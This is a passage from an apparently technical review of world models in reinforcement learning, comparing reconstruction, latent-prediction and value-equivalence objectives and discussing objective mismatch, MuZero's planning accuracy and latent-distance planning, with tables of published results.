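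A model trained only on rewards and values can give both rooms the same latent state, because the same reward follows in each. The merged state satisfies value equivalence for every policy in the old task. The coarsest bisimulation for the old task also merges the rooms, even though *Temporally Abstract Bisimulation in Learned World Models* (2026) describes bisimulation as one of the strictest forms of abstraction.

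Suppose a new task gives a reward of 1 in room A and 0 in room B. Engineers freeze the model and train a new reward predictor on data with equal numbers of visits to each room. The predictor receives the same input in both rooms, so its best estimate is 0.5 for each. The planner therefore has no basis for choosing between left and right. If it chooses at random, its average reward is 0.5, while an agent that always turned left would get 1. Training the reward predictor on more data would not help, because the frozen latent state lacks the information needed to tell the rooms apart.

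A model that reconstructs images can't merge the rooms. There are 2 × 1,024 = 2,048 equally likely images, so identifying one takes log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits, of which 10 describe the pattern and 1 describes the room. The latent state supports the new task, but 10 of those 11 bits are useless for it.

DreamerV3's loss does little to discourage storing the pattern. If its decoder could assign an exact probability to each pattern, storing the pattern would lower the reconstruction term by 10 bits, or about 6.9 nats, and raise the penalty on unpredictable codes by at most 0.1 × 6.9 ≈ 0.7 nats. In practice the decoder's loss is a squared pixel error, so the benefit also depends on the screen's size and brightness. A model trained only to predict the distribution of the next image would not need to store the current pattern, because it carries no information about the next one.

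With latent prediction, the model can encode the room and ignore the pattern. Suppose the latent state is one number, and a defence against collapse requires it to be +1 half the time and −1 the other half. If the number encodes the room, the predictor can compute its next value from the action on entry, and from the current value after that, so the squared error is 0. If the number encodes whether the pattern is one of the first 512, its next value is equally likely to be +1 or −1. The best prediction is then 0, and the squared error is always 1. Encoding the room therefore gives a lower loss, even though the reward in the old task was the same in both rooms.

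Another new task could depend on the pattern. Suppose each room has two buttons, and the agent earns a reward of 1 for pressing the left button when the screen shows one of the first 512 patterns and the right button otherwise. The table gives each frozen model's average reward, assuming its latent state contains only what its loss favours.

| Prediction target | What the latent state contains | Only room A pays | The pattern decides which button pays |
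|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards and values of the old task | Neither room nor pattern | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Own next latent state | Room | 1 | 0.5 |
| Images, by reconstruction | Room and pattern | 1 | 1 |

### Predictable distractions and unpredictable signals

The advantage of latent prediction in this example depends on the screen being unpredictable. If the screen played a fixed loop of the 1,024 patterns, starting at a random point in each episode, the model could predict every pattern from the one before. Encoding the loop would then add no error. Defences against collapse also favour encodings that are spread out, and the loop's 1,024 positions would spread them out much more than two rooms can. A small latent state might therefore use all its capacity on the loop and leave out the room.

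Sobal and colleagues (2022), in *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features*, tested a similar case with images of a dot that moves according to the agent's actions. They trained models on a million short sequences and measured how well a linear readout could locate the dot. Latent prediction worked well when the noisy background changed at every step. It failed when the background changed only between sequences, with either a VICReg loss or a contrastive one. Reconstruction worked with both kinds of noise unless the noise was very bright.

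They also explain why VICReg doesn't prevent the failure. An encoder that copies the fixed noise predicts its next output perfectly. The copied numbers vary between sequences and are independent of one another, so the variance and covariance penalties are also zero. The total loss is therefore zero, although the encoding contains nothing about the dot.

Newer defences have not solved this problem. *Slow-Feature Goal Scoring for Planning and Steering Manipulation Policies with World Models* (2026) reports that LeWorldModel, which uses SIGReg, failed in the same way on a simulated robot scene. With fixed noise in the images, a linear readout could recover neither the gripper's position nor the cube's. *Towards Principled Representation Learning from Videos for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves more broadly that no method of learning from video alone is efficient in the worst case if the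 video contains noise that the agent doesn't control. In one constructed example, a contrastive loss over time can't distinguish an encoder of the true state from an encoder of the noise, however little noise there is. Predicting the next observation favours the true state as long as the noise is limited.

In *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features*, Pendharkar (2026) studies the opposite case, in which the unpredictable part of the image matters. A small patch in the corner of a 12 × 12 image was randomly light or dark at each step and determined which action earned a reward, while the rest of the image changed predictably. Pendharkar trained the same encoder with different losses and tested whether a linear classifier could tell from the latent state whether the patch was light or dark, which guessing would get right half the time.

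| Training loss | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|
| Latent prediction | 0.51 |
| Latent prediction with actions as input | 0.52 |
| Image reconstruction | 1.00 |
| Latent prediction and reward prediction | 1.00 |

The latent states still varied in about 40 independent directions, so they had not collapsed. Increasing the latent state from 16 to 1,024 numbers raised the accuracy of latent prediction only from 0.51 to 0.56, so its size was not the problem either. In a related environment, Pendharkar made the patch gradually more predictable without changing its effect on the reward, and latent prediction kept the patch only as it became predictable. So the encoder had dropped the patch because it was hard to predict, regardless of whether it affected the reward.

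Adding reward prediction worked even when only 2 per cent of the steps had reward labels, giving an accuracy of 0.77. But those labels came from the task that depended on the patch. If that task is unknown when the model is trained, its rewards can't be used to train the encoder to keep information about the patch.

Unpredictable features are not always lost, however. Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg (2026), in *Predictive Closure*, argue that latent prediction selects features as a set. A traffic light may change at random, but its present colour helps to predict whether a cyclist will ride or stop. They prove that, among the sets S that fit the latent state's capacity, an ideally trained encoder selects one with the largest

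I(S_t ; S_{t+1}),

the mutual information between the set's present and next values, which measures how much the first reveals about the second. A random pattern that affects nothing else contributes zero. If the pattern decided whether a lamp in the room came on at the next step, keeping it could reduce the error in predicting the lamp by more than it added.

Their experiment used a random two-coloured light beside two pictures, one of which changed at each step. As the researchers made the light a better guide to which picture would change, a classifier could read the light's colour more accurately from the latent state, although the light remained equally unpredictable. The latent state had only three numbers and the images were artificial, so the result shows that the effect exists but not how large it is in a practical world model.

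### The behaviour that produced the data

The two-room argument assumes that the model has seen both rooms. If the old policy always turned left, the data would contain no visits to room B, and no prediction target could supply the missing information. Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026), in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, give a more general analysis of what such data can teach. They distinguish three things that a model can describe:

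- the environment, meaning which observations follow from any sequence of actions
- the agent, meaning which actions follow from any sequence of observations
- the joint system, meaning which actions and observations occur when this agent acts in this environment

A model of the joint system of agent and environment can predict every recorded episode correctly without making valid predictions about actions the agent never takes. Baltieri and colleagues show how much smaller such a model can be than a model of the environment alone, using an environment with one hidden bit. One action resets the bit at random and the other leaves it alone, and after each action the agent gets a noisy reading of the bit. While the agent leaves the bit alone, it can keep gathering evidence, and each new total may call for a different prediction, so a minimal model of the environment needs infinitely many states.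 But if the data come from a controller that always resets the bit after leaving it alone once or twice, a minimal model of the joint system needs only five.

They also prove that the joint model contains enough information to reconstruct how the environment responds to the actions the controller might take. In the example, this restricted environment model has six states, five ordinary and one for any action the controller would not take.

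Suppose a new task rewards the agent for guessing the bit correctly, and each reading is right 80 per cent of the time. After three matching readings, the most the old controller ever collected, the guess has a 98.5 per cent chance of being right. A fourth would raise that to 99.6 per cent, but the five-state model has no state for that much evidence. It therefore could not predict the benefit of waiting longer, even though it predicted the old controller's observations perfectly.

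### Limits of the argument

A loss can allow a model to merge two rooms without forcing it to. Networks often keep more information than their training requires, and *Learning Task-Sufficient World Models by Synergizing Agentic Exploration and Structured Modeling* finds that the latent states of existing world models often retain many factors irrelevant to control. A model trained on rewards and values might encode the two rooms differently because they look different and nothing in training pushed their encodings together. It would then earn 1 in the new task, although its loss did not guarantee this.

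Networks can also lose information that their target favours, as may have happened to the one-pixel ball in Video Pinball. In Pendharkar's experiments, the purely self-predictive models failed to keep even a patch that the agent's actions controlled. The agent also controls the room in the two-room example, so latent prediction might fail to keep it in practice. Limited capacity also matters. Levy and colleagues trained models on a cycle of pictures that helped predict one another, and enlarged the cycle from 2 to 16 pictures without weakening the average link between them. The latent state represented the pictures less accurately each time the cycle grew.

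The gap between targets should also shrink as the training tasks become more varied. If even one of the old training tasks had given reward only in room A, the reward loss would have made the model distinguish the rooms. Walsh and colleagues apply this idea in a transfer algorithm that keeps every feature needed by any training task. They warn that these features may not be enough if the training tasks are few or the new task is rare. Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025) prove in *General agents need world models* that if an agent has many multi-step goals, its implicit world model can be extracted from its policy, and that this model must become more accurate as the agent performs better or its goals become more complex. Varied goals can therefore teach an agent much of what an observation model would learn.

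## Does a more accurate model make a better agent?

A more accurate world model does not always make a better agent. In the three-state environment of Grimm and colleagues, the model that fitted the data best led the agent to the worse action. Engineers usually train a world model to predict well, assuming that better predictions lead to better actions. The gap between the loss that trains the model and the return that the agent should maximise is called objective mismatch.

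### What accuracy guarantees

There is a theoretical reason to expect accuracy to help. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, quote a limit on how far a policy's return in the model can differ from its return in the environment:

| J_model(π) − J_env(π) | ≤ [ √2 γ R_max / (1 − γ)² ] × ( √ε_m + 2√ε_π ).

Here J is the expected discounted return of policy π, and R_max is the largest possible size of a reward. The model's error ε_m is the KL divergence between the true and predicted next-state distributions, averaged over the situations that the data-collecting policy visits. ε_π is the most that π can diverge from the data-collecting policy. A smaller ε_m lowers the bound, which is the usual justification for training the model by maximum likelihood.

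The second term doesn't depend on the model. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1 and γ is 0.9, so that every return lies between −10 and 10. Even if the model is perfect on its own data, a policy divergence of 0.01 nats gives a limit of about 25, which exceeds the largest possible difference between two returns, 20. A policy that pressed each of two buttons half the time reaches this divergence by shifting to 57 and 43 per cent. The formula covers the worst case, and real agents usually do better, but it guarantees little for an agent meant to improve on its old behaviour. Wei and colleagues add that in complex environments a limited network may never bring ε_m to zero, however much data it has.

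### Models that predict well and control badly

Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, named the problem and measured it on two simulated tasks. They trained 1,000 models for cartpole, the balancing problem described earlier, and 2,400 for half cheetah, in which the agent makes a two-legged robot run. They planned with each model using the cross-entropy method, then compared the average reward over ten trials with the model's log-likelihood on recorded transitions.

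The relationship between a model's likelihood and the agent's reward depended on which transitions were used to compute the likelihood. On recordings of expert behaviour, models with a higher likelihood tended to earn more reward, though with wide scatter. On data spread over all possible states and actions, there was no clear trend. This makes sense for a planner that visits only a small part of the state space, because errors elsewhere lower the likelihood without affecting any decision. The relationship was also tighter when the likelihood was computed on stretches of a single trajectory instead of shuffled transitions, so some of the mismatch between accuracy and reward comes from how researchers measure accuracy.

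Within a single training run on cartpole, with training data from the whole state space, the reward earned using the probabilistic models also peaked and then fell, even though their error on held-out data was still slowly falling after 500 passes through the data.

Lambert and colleagues deliberately attacked a cartpole model that earned a reward of 176, close to the maximum of about 180. They searched for a way to lower the reward without lowering the likelihood by changing only the last layer, which holds about 1 per cent of the network's parameters. The reward fell to 98, and the likelihood slightly improved. Along an expert trajectory, the actions planned with the original and altered models looked much the same except around step 25, where a small change in the predictions altered the plan. The attack proves that an accurate model can produce a bad controller, but it doesn't measure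 how often this happens with ordinary training. A planner that searches for high predicted returns may find such errors without an attack, as a later section explains.

As a first remedy, the researchers gave less weight to training errors far from an expert's trajectory. The cartpole agent then learned from fewer examples, but the method requires knowing the best trajectory in advance. Concentrating accuracy on one task may also make a model less useful for others. A model trained on data collected while the cart stayed near the centre of its track worked well for nearby target positions and worse for distant ones, which the data hardly covered.

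### Four families of remedy

Wei and colleagues reviewed 46 papers that try to align the model's training with the agent's decisions, and sorted them into four families.

**Distribution correction** compensates for training on the wrong samples. In the corridor example, suppose the model predicts the doorway with probability 0.9 and the rug with 0.1, but the true probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. The agent can weight imagined doorways by 0.8/0.9 and imagined rugs by 0.2/0.1, which restores the correct average value of 9. The agent doesn't know the true probabilities, but it can estimate the ratios by training a classifier to tell real transitions from imagined ones. The weights multiply along a rollout, so a few imagined trajectories can dominate the average. Other methods in this family correct for data from an outdated policy.

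**Control as inference** derives the losses for both the model and the policy from one probability problem. The problem treats success as something the agent has already observed, and the solution is the behaviour that would make that observation likely.

**Value equivalence**, the most common approach in the survey, includes MuZero and the value-aware losses described earlier.

**Differentiable planning** makes the planner part of the network, so the training algorithm can trace a bad result back through the plan to the predictions that caused it and change them. Lambert and colleagues wrote in 2020 that this was an exact solution in theory but had proved hard to scale to complex systems.

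One argument against this redesign is that, as Wei and colleagues note, learning from single transitions is theoretically optimal if the agent also tracks its uncertainty about the model and accounts for it when planning. Doing so exactly is generally intractable, so in practice the agent has to plan with a model whose errors it does not fully know.

### Do better pictures make a more useful video model?

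Lambert and colleagues' experiments used a few physical measurements, such as the angle of the pole. A video model predicts thousands of pixels, so it has many more ways to be accurate about things that don't matter. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents*, whose hybrid encoders an earlier section described, tests whether a world model's image quality tracks its usefulness. Three robot policies, OpenVLA, Octo and RT-1-X, attempted 17 tasks inside each world model, and Claude Opus 5.5 judged from the generated frames whether each attempt succeeded. The researchers then correlated these success rates with those the same policies had achieved on a real robot.

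The table gives results after 200,000 updates of the world model. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares generated frames with real ones, and the Fréchet Video Distance (FVD) does the same for videos. Lower is better for every measure except the correlations. Steps are denoising passes.

| Encoder's training loss | Pixel error, familiar setups (× 1,000) | Pixel error, new setups (× 1,000) | FID | FVD | Correlation with real success, 10 steps | Correlation, 2 steps |
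|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 12.14 | 34.53 | 12.1 | 28.4 | 0.61 | 0.20 |
| Reconstruction and inverse dynamics | 11.56 | 31.19 | 8.9 | 28.1 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Reconstruction and latent prediction | 12.85 | 26.00 | 14.2 | 37.7 | 0.69 | 0.68 |

With latent prediction, the model did worst on three of the four image measures and best at predicting real success. But the advantage at ten steps is weak evidence, because each row's correlations come from a single trained model. Judging by the variation in results between tasks, differences as large as 0.07 and 0.05 would arise by chance about 8 or 9 per cent of the time. Latent prediction also did better than reconstruction on some image measures, with lower error on new robot setups and better scores on two measures of perceptual similarity.

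The gap at two steps is much larger and is unlikely to be due to chance. Within each policy, the reconstruction model distinguished easy tasks from hard ones about as well as before, but after 100,000 updates it ranked Octo above OpenVLA, the reverse of their order on the real robot. Compared with human labels, the judge also misclassified six of 48 recordings of real attempts, each time counting a failure as a success.

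"Accuracy" can also refer to how well a model predicts either its own encodings or the pixels. After 100,000 updates, the latent-prediction model's error in forecasting its next encoding was 0.046 of the encodings' variance, compared with 0.212 for reconstruction with the same type of decoder. An encoder can lower this error by discarding information, so in a separate experiment the researchers trained every encoder to the same reconstruction error. The world model with latent prediction still had 14 per cent less pixel error on new robot setups and 3 per cent less on familiar ones, though its encoder needed about 35 times as many updates. This is good evidence that predictable encodings help a video model. However, the study used the model to evaluate existing policies, not to choose actions, so it does not show whether an agent that planned with the model would act better.

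### Does the latent state reveal the action?

Another way to assess a representation without training a full agent is to test what information it contains. In *What Makes Video World Model Latents Action-Relevant*, Yeom, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a small network, called a probe, to recover a simulated robot arm's movements from the encodings of ten vision models. They report the probe's R², which is 1 for perfect recovery and 0 for always guessing the average movement.

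Pixel accuracy was a poor guide to this score. Five models whose decoded images were almost equally accurate scored from 0.16 to 0.84, and the models with the most accurate pixels scored zero or below. V-JEPA 2, which had learned by predicting encodings of hidden parts of videos and then received extra training in inverse dynamics, scored highest. Before the extra training, however, it scored 0.40, while VideoMAE, which had learned by reconstructing hidden pixels in videos, scored 0.46, so the top score does not show that latent prediction beats reconstruction. The models also differ in architecture and training data, and Yeom and colleagues state that the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training objective.

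Their stronger evidence comes from giving the same starting model different kinds of extra training. One version was trained on inverse dynamics with the true actions, a second on inverse dynamics with actions shuffled among the frames of the same task, and a third on latent prediction with actions as input.

| Model | Before extra training | True actions | Shuffled actions | Predicting the next encoding |
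|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | 0.455 | 0.863 | 0.184 | 0.326 |
| VideoMAE | 0.513 | 0.829 | 0.422 | 0.454 |
| Web-DINO (trained on still images) | 0.075 | 0.156 | 0.063 | −0.071 |

The shuffled version received as many updates as the true one, so extra training alone can't explain the gain. These scores cover only four of the 26 held-out tasks. On all 26, V-JEPA 2's score without extra training fell from 0.449 to −0.006, no better than guessing the average. The advantage of true over shuffled actions remained on the full set, at 0.84 for V-JEPA 2 and 0.58 for VideoMAE.

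A world model with a low probe score isn't necessarily bad. Predicting the next encoding lowered the score of all three models, probably because the predictor receives the action as an input, so the encoder doesn't have to store it. In the same study, a video diffusion model scored 0.26 when trained without action inputs and −0.32 when trained with them, although an agent can compare actions only with the model that takes them as inputs.

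The link to control was also weak. Yeom and colleagues fine-tuned a robot policy, π0.5, with an extra loss that pulled its internal states toward the encodings of a chosen model. When they moved the objects in a set of long tasks, success rose from 8 per cent to 23 per cent with V-JEPA 2 and 24 per cent with a diffusion model, both trained on true actions. Shuffled targets and a random encoder gave 14 or 15 per cent, so part of the gain didn't depend on what the encodings contained. Averaged over all the changes tested, no target clearly beat the 68.7 per cent success rate of the policy without the extra loss. Nearly all of these figures come from single runs.

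### Training a text agent on the wrong observations

Language models that act in text environments allow a cleaner test, because researchers can replace one observation without changing anything else. Several recent methods try to improve such an agent's actions by training it to predict what it will read after each one. In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested whether the predictions have to be right for the agent to improve.

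One experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight language model, on 20,000 recorded steps from ALFWorld, a text game of household chores. For each step, the model wrote several predictions of the next observation. In two versions of the training, a prediction earned a reward of 1 if its meaning was close enough to a target and 0 otherwise. The target was the true next observation in the first version and a real observation from another step in the second. In a third version, a coin flip decided the reward. The same network then played the game without using a separate world model to plan, so the training could help only by changing how it chose actions.

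| Training signal | Correct predictions (%) | Success per attempt (%) | Tasks solved at least once in 64 attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.75 | 11.48 | 56.20 |
| True next observation | 57.00 | 37.30 | 83.94 |
| Mismatched observation | 27.25 | 34.55 | 83.21 |
| Coin flip | 52.75 | 30.41 | 87.23 |

Training on wrong answers made the agent's predictions much worse, but the agent kept 89 per cent of the gain in success per attempt. The coin-flip agent kept 73 per cent. When the prompt no longer listed the permitted actions, the agent trained on true observations succeeded on 8.95 per cent of attempts, while the other two each succeeded on more than 14 per cent.

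The agent's behaviour suggests that the gains came from correcting basic faults. Before training, 63 per cent of its steps produced no valid action, and in 25 per cent it repeated itself. After training on coin flips, these figures were 20 and 2 per cent. An agent with such faults can gain a lot from almost any practice, and a stronger one might have gained less from the coin flips.

The audit doesn't rule out a benefit from correct predictions. True observations gave the best success per attempt when the permitted actions were listed, but their lead over mismatched ones was only 2.75 percentage points, and results vary between runs (the developers of the original training method reported 32.6 ± 2.1 per cent over three). On ScienceWorld, a harder game of school science experiments, true observations nearly doubled prediction accuracy, from 37 to 72 per cent, but success per attempt rose only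 from 0.73 to 1.65 per cent, against 1.14 per cent with mismatched observations. The agent succeeded too rarely for the comparison to be very informative. Che and colleagues also cite a controlled study of Rubik's cubes that suggests accurate predictions can help. Training on true cube states made the state easier to read from the network, and networks in which it was easier to read gained more from later reinforcement learning.

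### Valuing what the model predicts

The agent in the audit learned to predict but never had to use its predictions. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes predictions part of the learning algorithm. At each step, the policy proposes four actions and carries out the first. A separate world model predicts the observation that would follow each action, and the critic estimates the chance of success from there. Training then makes the action with the best predicted result more likely and the others less likely. It also uses the average of the four estimates as an extra target for the critic. Both signals get more weight when similar comparisons earlier in training agreed with real outcomes. Once trained, the policy acts without the world model.

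This method, called WM-PPO, had a success rate of 87.5 per cent on ALFWorld and 52.9 per cent on ScienceWorld, compared with 63.5 and 39.3 per cent for ordinary PPO. Both used roughly the same amount of real experience, but WM-PPO used 2.7 to 3.8 times as many GPU-hours per round of training.

Their most direct evidence about accuracy comes from a preliminary test in which they kept the policy and critic fixed and changed only the source of the predictions. At every step in ALFWorld, the agent chose among four proposed actions.

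| How the agent chose | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Most frequently proposed action | 56.9 |
| Critic's value, next observation predicted by an untrained model | 61.7 |
| Critic's value, next observation predicted by a trained model | 66.4 |
| Critic's value, true next observation | 70.4 |

Here better predictions did lead to better actions. But even the trained model exactly predicted only 26 per cent of observations that revealed new objects, such as the contents of a closed drawer, compared with 99.7 per cent of those that followed from what the agent had already seen.

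The study's controls show that the full training results are harder to attribute to prediction. WM-PPO replays part of an episode and then tries a different action, which gives it unusually informative experience. The table separates the effect of this experience from the effect of the predictions. The third row leaves out the extra critic target, so it differs from the second only in using predicted observations to compare actions.

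| Training method | ALFWorld success (%) | ScienceWorld success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 63.5 | 39.3 |
| PPO with replayed branches, no predictions | 78.5 | 40.8 |
| Branches, actions compared through predicted observations | 88.4 | 47.2 |
| Branches, actions compared through directly learned values | 84.4 | 46.1 |
| As the third row, but with the world model frozen early | 76.3 | 38.7 |
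| PPO with a loss for predicting observations | 85.4 | 35.6 |

On ALFWorld, branching alone accounts for more than half the gain over PPO. Predicted observations increase the gain in both games, and the frozen model's result suggests that they must stay accurate as the policy changes, though that result comes from a single run. But a network that learned each action's value directly, without predicting any observation, did nearly as well. Its results varied by 9.0 points between runs on ALFWorld and 5.2 on ScienceWorld, too much to establish a difference between the two methods. Adding the critic target raised WM-PPO to 52.9 per cent on ScienceWorld, but the network that learned values directly had no such target.

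The method in the last row resembles the training that Che and colleagues audited, since the policy itself learns to predict and its predictions are never used. This method helped greatly in ALFWorld and not at all in ScienceWorld. The audit gives a reason to doubt that the ALFWorld gain came from knowledge of the environment. It gives much less reason to doubt WM-PPO, which would favour the wrong actions if its predictions distorted the critic's estimates. The two studies are compatible because practice at prediction can improve an agent for reasons unrelated to what it predicts, and correct predictions can also improve decisions that depend on them.

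### Controls for a claim that prediction helps

A before-and-after comparison can't separate these explanations. The control most often missing is a second agent that gets the same training with the wrong content. Real observations from other steps work better for this than random text, because they keep the environment's style and vocabulary and break only the link between an action and its result. Researchers also have to check that the wrong content affected prediction accuracy as intended. In ALFWorld, training on coin flips raised the share of correct predictions by 7 points and training on true observations raised it by 11, so comparing those two agents is a weak test of whether accuracy matters. The agent trained on mismatched observations is a better comparison because its predictions became much worse.

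A video model needs a similar check, since it can produce convincing footage while ignoring the action. The predictable-latents researchers reran their rollouts with actions from other clips. Pixel error on familiar setups rose by at least 62 per cent, which confirms the models were using the actions.

If the method also changes how the agent gathers experience, a control must gather experience the same way without using predictions, as the branching version of PPO does. If the claim is specifically about predicting observations, the comparison should include an agent that learns values directly from the same data. The final measure must be the agent's success over several training runs, because neither probe scores nor image quality has proved a reliable substitute.

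None of the main comparisons in the WM-PPO study trains the world model on mismatched observations, an experiment that would connect the two studies of text agents. If WM-PPO kept most of its gain with a world model that had learned the wrong consequences, the gain would have to come from the extra updates or the branching. If the gain disappeared, or the method's reliability check filtered out the predictions, that would be strong evidence that the agent had been learning from the model's correct predictions.

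## Can the agent plan beyond the behaviour that trained its model?

A world model learns from the actions an agent took, but a planner uses it to compare actions the agent might take. Suppose an agent has four actions and picks its favourite 97 per cent of the time. Over four steps there are 256 possible sequences. The agent picks its favourite action at every step about 89 per cent of the time, and the other 255 sequences share the remaining 11 per cent. A model can therefore have a low average error on recorded data and still be wrong about nearly every alternative a planner would consider.

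### How accurately MuZero's model evaluates other behaviour

MuZero's loss compares predictions with data only along action sequences that the agent really took. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) measured how well the resulting models evaluate other sequences. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, 30 on a deterministic version of Lunar Lander, in which the agent lands a spacecraft, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They saved each agent at several stages of training. For a sequence of h actions, they defined the model's error as

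| Σ_{k=0}^{h−1} γ^k ( r_{t+k} − r̂_{t+k} ) |,

where r is the reward in the real environment and r̂ is the model's prediction. To evaluate a policy, they averaged the difference over the sequences that the policy would produce.

Even for the agent's own behaviour, the error was close to zero only over short horizons. It increased with the horizon, up to the longest one used in training, which was ten steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and five in Breakout. The models were therefore not value equivalent even for the policy that collected their data.

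The researchers then evaluated every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and four in the other two environments. The less likely the agent was to choose a sequence, the larger the model's error. This held in all three environments and throughout training. The trend seemed to get stronger as training went on, possibly because the agent's behaviour became less varied.

He et al. also used the model from one stage of training to evaluate the same agent's policy from another. Each model was most accurate for the policy from its own stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors when evaluating later, better policies. This limits what planning can achieve, because a longer search won't find a better policy if the model predicts the wrong rewards for it. The effect was weaker in Breakout, where five steps may be too few for different policies to earn different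 rewards.

### How the policy prior protects the search

MuZero's tree search does not treat all actions alike. It picks the action with the highest

Q(s, a) + c P(a | s) √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)),

where P(a | s) is the probability that the policy network gives to the action, called the policy prior, and c is about 1.25. After 49 simulations, the second term for an action that the search has never tried is 1.25 × 7 × P. With four actions and a uniform prior, that is about 2.2. If the prior gives the action a probability of only 1 per cent, it is about 0.09. When values lie between 0 and 1, a small advantage elsewhere is then enough to keep the search away from that action.

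He and colleagues removed this guidance by giving every action the same prior. They also replaced the value network with random rollouts inside the model, so that the result would depend on the model's own predictions. In Cart Pole, the unguided search worked somewhat, but much less well than with the true dynamics. In Lunar Lander and Breakout, it failed completely. When they restored the prior, a long enough search did better than the prior alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, though the improvement was much smaller than with the true dynamics. In Breakout, the search never beat the prior.

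A prior also saves time by directing the search to good moves first. Extra simulations should make up for the loss of that benefit, and with the true dynamics they did so fairly quickly. They did not with the learned model, which suggests that the prior also helps in another way. In Cart Pole agents after 2,000 training steps, He and colleagues found that the guided search stayed closer to the prior's choices than the unguided search did, and that the model's value errors were smaller along the sequences it explored. The prior learns to imitate the behaviour that collected the data, so it favours the actions for which the model is most accurate. This also makes the search less likely to find good behaviour that the agent has rarely tried.

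### How much planning adds after training

Search may add little after training if it stays close to what the policy would do anyway. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) separates three uses of MuZero's search: computing training targets, choosing actions during training, and choosing actions at test time. The experiments covered eight tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots, 9 × 9 Go and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. The table gives median scores, where 0 is an untrained policy and 100 is the full agent.

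| Use of the full tree search | Median score |
|---|---|
| None (the model looks only one step ahead for training targets) | 46.7 |
| Choosing actions during training | 66.7 |
| Computing training targets | 68.5 |
| Both of these | 90.3 |
| Both of these, and choosing actions at test time | 100 |

Most of the benefit came during training. Searching at test time made a large difference only in Go and in Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-link pendulum. More search was not reliably better either. When the agents used up to 625 simulations per move, well above the 10 to 50 they had trained with on these tasks, the median score fell 4.7 points below the full agent's. (This test left out Go.)

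Search can do little to improve a policy that is already close to the best possible. This may explain the apparent conflict between these results and those of He and colleagues, who included agents at early stages of training and found that search helped substantially throughout.

Hamrick and colleagues also replaced the learned model with the real simulator. With 25 or more simulations, this raised scores by only about 2 points, so errors in the model were not the main obstacle. Breadth-first search, which ignores the prior and tries every action at one depth before going deeper, caused a very large drop in scores even with the simulator. In Sokoban, which has five actions, this search with five simulations tries each action once and picks the one that leads to the highest estimated value. It did much worse than following the prior without any search. The value network was the only learned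 part still in use, so its estimates must also have been unreliable after moves the agent rarely makes. An agent with a perfect model could therefore still plan badly.

Agents trained on 5, 10 or 100 mazes of Minipacman, a simplified version of Ms. Pac-Man, showed a similar limit in new mazes. Searching with the learned model helped very slightly up to 125 simulations and then hurt. Searching with the simulator helped somewhat more, especially after training on few mazes, but scores levelled off well below those of agents trained directly on the new mazes.

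He and colleagues suggest that reconstruction or latent prediction might generalise better than value equivalence when data are scarce, because they give the model more to learn from. Hamrick and colleagues reran some of their own experiments with a MuZero that also reconstructed its observations. The model became slightly more accurate, but the overall pattern of results stayed the same. This is evidence that the value-equivalence loss isn't the only problem, although it doesn't show how reconstruction would change the errors that He and colleagues measured.

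### Why distance to a goal can mislead

Planners such as LeWorldModel and DINO-WM have no value network and score a plan by the latent distance between its predicted end and the goal image. Nothing in training makes this distance a measure of progress. If the goal is just behind a wall, the agent may have to move away from it to reach the door, and the distance rises along the way. The encoding can also leave out something the task depends on, such as the red ball in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues. Moving the ball to the right place then barely changes the distance.

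It also matters when the planner measures the distance. An agent that plans 25 steps but replans after five chooses its plan based on a state it may never reach. In *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, Vesessook and Yang repaired planning in Push-T and the two-room task by measuring the distance at the end of the steps the agent will carry out. Adding up costs along the whole plan helped substantially on a broader set of tasks. A model can therefore seem worse than it is because its planner measures the cost at the wrong time.

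In *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?*, Terver, Yang and colleagues (2025) varied the parts of these planning systems one at a time, mostly with a frozen image encoder. They report that a model can accurately predict the results of many actions and still fail at planning. In a task with two rooms separated by a wall, two ways of feeding actions into the predictor gave identical prediction losses, but one led to significantly better planning.

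The cross-entropy method with a squared distance did best overall, though the best search method depended on the task. Gradient descent on the distance did well on simulated arm tasks where the arm could move straight to its goal, but got stuck in mazes and on real robot data. Information about the robot's own joints and position also helped consistently. Without it, the arm got close to the goal and then oscillated, because the last few centimetres hardly changed the image encoding.

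With the best settings combined, the agents succeeded in 79 per cent of attempts on the wall task and 70 per cent on Push-T, compared with 64 and 66 per cent for DINO-WM. They remained weak at manipulating objects in Robocasa, a kitchen simulator absent from their training data, where they placed an object correctly in 31 per cent of attempts. V-JEPA-2-AC, an earlier model of the same kind, managed 33 per cent. Terver and colleagues trained all these models by latent prediction, so their results show how much planning success can vary with the same prediction target.

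### Replacing distance with likelihood

Distance is especially misleading when an action can have several results. Suppose a robot heads for a door that is open half the time. It ends up at position 10, the goal, if the door is open, and at position 0 if it is shut. A deterministic predictor trained on squared error outputs the average, 5, which is a squared distance of 25 from the goal. Another action always takes the robot to position 6, at a squared distance of 16, so the planner prefers that action even though it never reaches the goal.

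Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation*, propose to score actions by how likely they make the goal. Their model, S-JEPA, learns to recover the encoding of a future observation from a noisy version of it, given the present situation and the actions in between. To score a series of actions a, the planner adds noise to the goal's encoding g and measures how well the model recovers it:

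E(a | g) = Σ_n λ_n E‖ f(g_n, n, a) − g ‖².

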